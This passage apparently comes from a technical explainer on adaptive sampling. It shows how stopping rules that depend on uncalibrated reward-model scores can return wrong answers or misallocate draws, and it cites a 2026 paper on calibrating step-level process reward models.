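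All these rules rely on the reward model's scores, so if a wrong answer gets an extremely high score, the system stops and returns it. Scores bunched in a narrow range can also fail to show which questions need more draws. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports this problem with the uncalibrated scores of a model that scores the steps of a solution. After calibration, accuracy rose smoothly as the rule used more draws. A developer whose scores cluster near 10 would probably need to calibrate them against judged quality before using them to decide when to stop.
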